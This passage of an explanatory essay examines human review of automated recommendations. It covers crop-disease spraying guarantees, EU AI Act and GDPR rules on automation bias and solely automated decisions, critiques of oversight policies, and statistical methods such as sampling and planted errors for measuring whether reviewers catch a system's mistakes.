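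Farmers can now also do the spraying themselves. The service tells them when to spray, with which product and at what dose. xarvio guarantees that the two leaves that matter most for a wheat plant's yield will be at least 80% healthy while the grain is still milky. The farmer checks the leaves with an app, and the company sends an independent specialist if the damage needs further assessment. Compensation depends on the extent of the damage and can cover possible harvest losses and the price of the service.

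This partly answers de Geus's objection that people won't act on someone else's model when they are responsible for the result. But it may discourage farmers from correcting the advice. xarvio's *Not just a promise. A guarantee* tells farmers to follow the recommendations and document what they spray, so a farmer who overrides one presumably risks losing the compensation.

Suppose the service advises against spraying, but a grower has seen spots on the leaves and thinks disease has a 30% chance of destroying 200 worth of crop. Without a guarantee, she should spray, because spraying costs 40 and waiting would cost her 60 on average. If a guarantee pays 160 of the loss, waiting costs her only 12, so she follows the advice. The average loss to her and the company together is still 60. Like the office reviewer, she now has a reason to accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

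The company's incentives depend on how it charges. If it received a fixed fee and paid for the fungicide itself, it would lose money on a needless spray and owe compensation for a missed one. But in an older description of the service, xarvio says farmers pay according to the number of applications needed, with the fungicide included. If, for example, a spray costs the company 30 and the farmer pays 50, the company earns 20 and also reduces the risk of a payout. It may still limit spraying because farmers would notice large bills, and it says it recommends spraying only when infection is a risk.

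The company reports that the guarantee's success rate was 99.2% in 2022 and 98% in 2023. The figures don't show whether the advice was better than what farmers would have done alone. Many fields might have had healthy leaves anyway, and spraying more than necessary would also raise the success rate. A guarantee on yield would be closer to what farmers care about, but yield depends on more things the company can't control. BASF (2025) announced a yield guarantee for rice growers in Japan, which combines soil treatment with weed control.

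### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Its list of high-risk uses does not include crop disease forecasts. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency towards automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

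The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in the National Law Review, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

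Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the explicit duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that deployers should share the duty. They also worry that providers will meet it by putting a notice in the instructions, which would not change a reviewer's workload or deadlines.

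Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. This would be hard to enforce, because one approved error rarely proves bias when a careful reviewer could have made the same mistake. Re-running a past review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at the reviewers' instructions or at how quickly the reviewers decided.

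Sometimes people can't agree on which decisions were wrong. In one example, the provider of a recruitment system counts it as fair if it selects minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers, and EU discrimination law doesn't require them to follow the provider's 80% rule.

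Laux and Ruschemeier also think the law could encourage overcorrection. Its warning to reviewers covers relying on AI too much but not too little, so a provider might design a system that encourages people to reject good recommendations. A suspicious reviewer could then wrongly refuse someone a loan, which harms the applicant as much as a wrong refusal by a machine.

### Decisions made by a machine alone

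Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people usually have a right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision.

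The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. If the reviewer only rubber-stamps recommendations, approving them without a check that could have changed the outcome, the organisation might avoid the rule without giving anyone more protection. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

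In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply even when a lender's employee makes the final decision.

UK law now differs because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act makes it easier to automate significant decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations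 must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office set out a test similar to the European one in guidance written under the earlier law. Reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The UK has no general equivalent of the AI Act's Article 14.

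A regulator can't apply these tests by looking only at how often reviewers agree with a system. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system in 95% of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping its assessments, or the system may usually be right.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

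Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will check it. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto that person.

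A reviewer can improve a system's decisions and still help justify a bad purchase. Suppose an agency's staff are right in 85% of cases on their own, and the agency buys a system that is right in 80%, reassuring critics that staff will review every recommendation. In every hundred cases, the staff correct half of the system's 20 errors but wrongly reject 8 of its 80 right answers, which leaves 82 correct decisions. That is better than the system alone but worse than the staff alone, so the public would have been better served if the agency had never bought the system.

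Green doesn't conclude that people should stop reviewing algorithms' recommendations, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then have a say, in his view, before the agency adopts the algorithm. TechDispatch endorses this kind of vetting and adds that some systems, such as those that claim to read job applicants' emotions, should be rejected outright.

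One reply is that a committee can approve a system without proper scrutiny for the same reasons that a clerk accepts a score without checking it, such as lack of time or fear of upsetting a superior. Johann Laux, one of the two critics of Article 14, proposed in 2023 that organisations should design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or careless. TechDispatch summarises his principles, which include limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, published tests of how well the oversight works, and a right to challenge decisions in court. Like Green, Laux also wants organisations to justify using a system at all. He accepts that his proposal wouldn't remove all risk.

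In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that research has focused too much on one person working with one machine. She thinks reviewers learn to spot errors partly by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. She worries that confident, agreeable AI systems will make professionals less likely to ask each other for advice. No trial supports this theory, but it would be easy to test by giving some reviewers regular time to discuss difficult cases and checking whether they catch more errors than other reviewers.

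None of these replies resolves Green's worry about legitimacy. Better oversight makes an agency's promise to check a system more likely to be true, but the agency can make that promise whether or not it is true. Green's proposal to require evidence before an agency buys a system seems the most direct answer.

### What a reviewer needs

TechDispatch adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. TechDispatch also recommends that organisations provide enough time and training. The table lists these conditions alongside cases from TechDispatch and Elish in which one was missing.

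| Condition | What it means in practice | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can disagree without fear of punishment | Polish job centres where managers banned overrides |
| Time | The reviewer can examine the case as well as the output | Content moderators who must judge harmful posts within seconds |
| Competence | The reviewer knows the subject and how the system tends to fail | Basque judges and police who often lacked training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
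| Information | The reviewer can see evidence about the case and signs of failure | The Three Mile Island control room |
| Power to stop | The reviewer can halt the system in time, and halting it is safe | Boeing 737 MAX pilots who struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than they look. The pilots of Flight 447 had full control once the autopilot disconnected, but by then they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. A stop button is much more useful for a loan application, because the decision can be delayed.

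*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that spreads oversight over several roles. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct one wrong scan report, while a safety officer who sees the results of thousands of scans can notice that the system is getting worse. Still other people may be the ones who can retrain or withdraw it. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring case with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

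A second reviewer can add less than expected if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Suppose that one reviewer working alone misses 40% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only 16%. But if each relaxes and misses 60%, and their mistakes are still unrelated, both would miss 36%. The organisation would then pay twice as much to reduce missed errors from 40% to 36%.

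Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation could meet every requirement in the table and still have reviewers who make decisions worse, so it has to measure their effect on decisions.

### Measuring what review adds

An organisation can test whether review improves the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions by checking only the overrides. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a year and reviewers override 300 of them. Investigators establish the right answer for all 300 and find that the reviewers corrected 180 errors and introduced 120. Review therefore produced 60 more correct decisions than the system would have made alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

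To estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, the investigators need a random sample of the 9,700 approved recommendations. If they check 400 and find 12 errors, or 3%, there are probably about 290 among all the approvals, and the reviewers caught about 38% of the system's errors. With a sample this small, the true share caught could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. A smaller sample can easily contain no errors. If 1% of approved recommendations are wrong, this will happen in about 37% of random samples of 100.

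The investigators should not see the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, because either could anchor their own judgement. Mixing the overrides with the approvals also helps, so that they cannot guess which is which. If a second person disagrees with the first reviewer, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so it needs a more conclusive check. Even if they agree, they may have made the same mistake.

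TechDispatch warns that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect. Sampling also doesn't help people whose cases weren't in the sample. An organisation can check a larger share of the risky cases, but it must then correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

Sometimes only later results can show whether a decision was good, because nobody can establish the right answer from the file. The organisation can then randomly choose some cases to go through without review and compare their outcomes with those of reviewed cases. It would need about 13,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 90% to 91%. It should avoid this method where an unreviewed mistake could do serious or irreversible harm. A third group, in which staff decide without the system, would show whether the system was worth using.

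### Planting known errors

A planted error is a recommendation that a tester knows is wrong and inserts into a reviewer's workload to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which TechDispatch describes as a way to keep staff alert. At unpredictable moments, software adds a realistic image of a dangerous item to the X-rays a screener is checking. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it.

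The advantage is that the tester knows the right answer and doesn't have to wait for rare errors to occur naturally. But a few planted errors give only a rough result. If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

A more exact method, which works better for small numbers, gives these intervals for a reviewer who catches 60%:

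| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

After a test with 20 planted errors, a reviewer's true catch rate could still be anywhere from barely a third to four in five. Ranking staff by these results would mostly reflect luck. Planting 100 errors for one reviewer would take 20 weeks at one per working day. Testing five reviewers with 20 errors each would be quicker and would give a reasonable estimate for the team, but not for any one of them.

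The tester also has to count how often the reviewer rejects recommendations known to be right, because someone who rejected 60% of all recommendations at random would catch, on average, 12 of 20 planted errors.

Planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If planted errors raised the share of wrong answers from 1% to 10%, the reviewer in the earlier example would catch 78% of errors instead of 49%, and the test would make her normal work look much better than it is. An organisation could plant errors permanently to keep her catching the larger share, but she would also reject more right answers and spend time on fake cases.

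Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, for example because the invented applicants all have new file numbers. If managers punish reviewers for missing fakes, the reviewers have a reason to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

The tester has to remove every planted error that the reviewer misses before anyone acts on it. This is easy with an image on an airport screen and harder when the reviewer's decision triggers other steps. For instance, if an officer in Ghana missed a planted error, the advice service could store it and send it to later farmers as expert-approved advice.

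A reviewer who scores well on planted errors may do worse on real ones, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. An officer who catches every banned pesticide in a test might still approve a legal product, at the right dose, for a disease the crop doesn't have.
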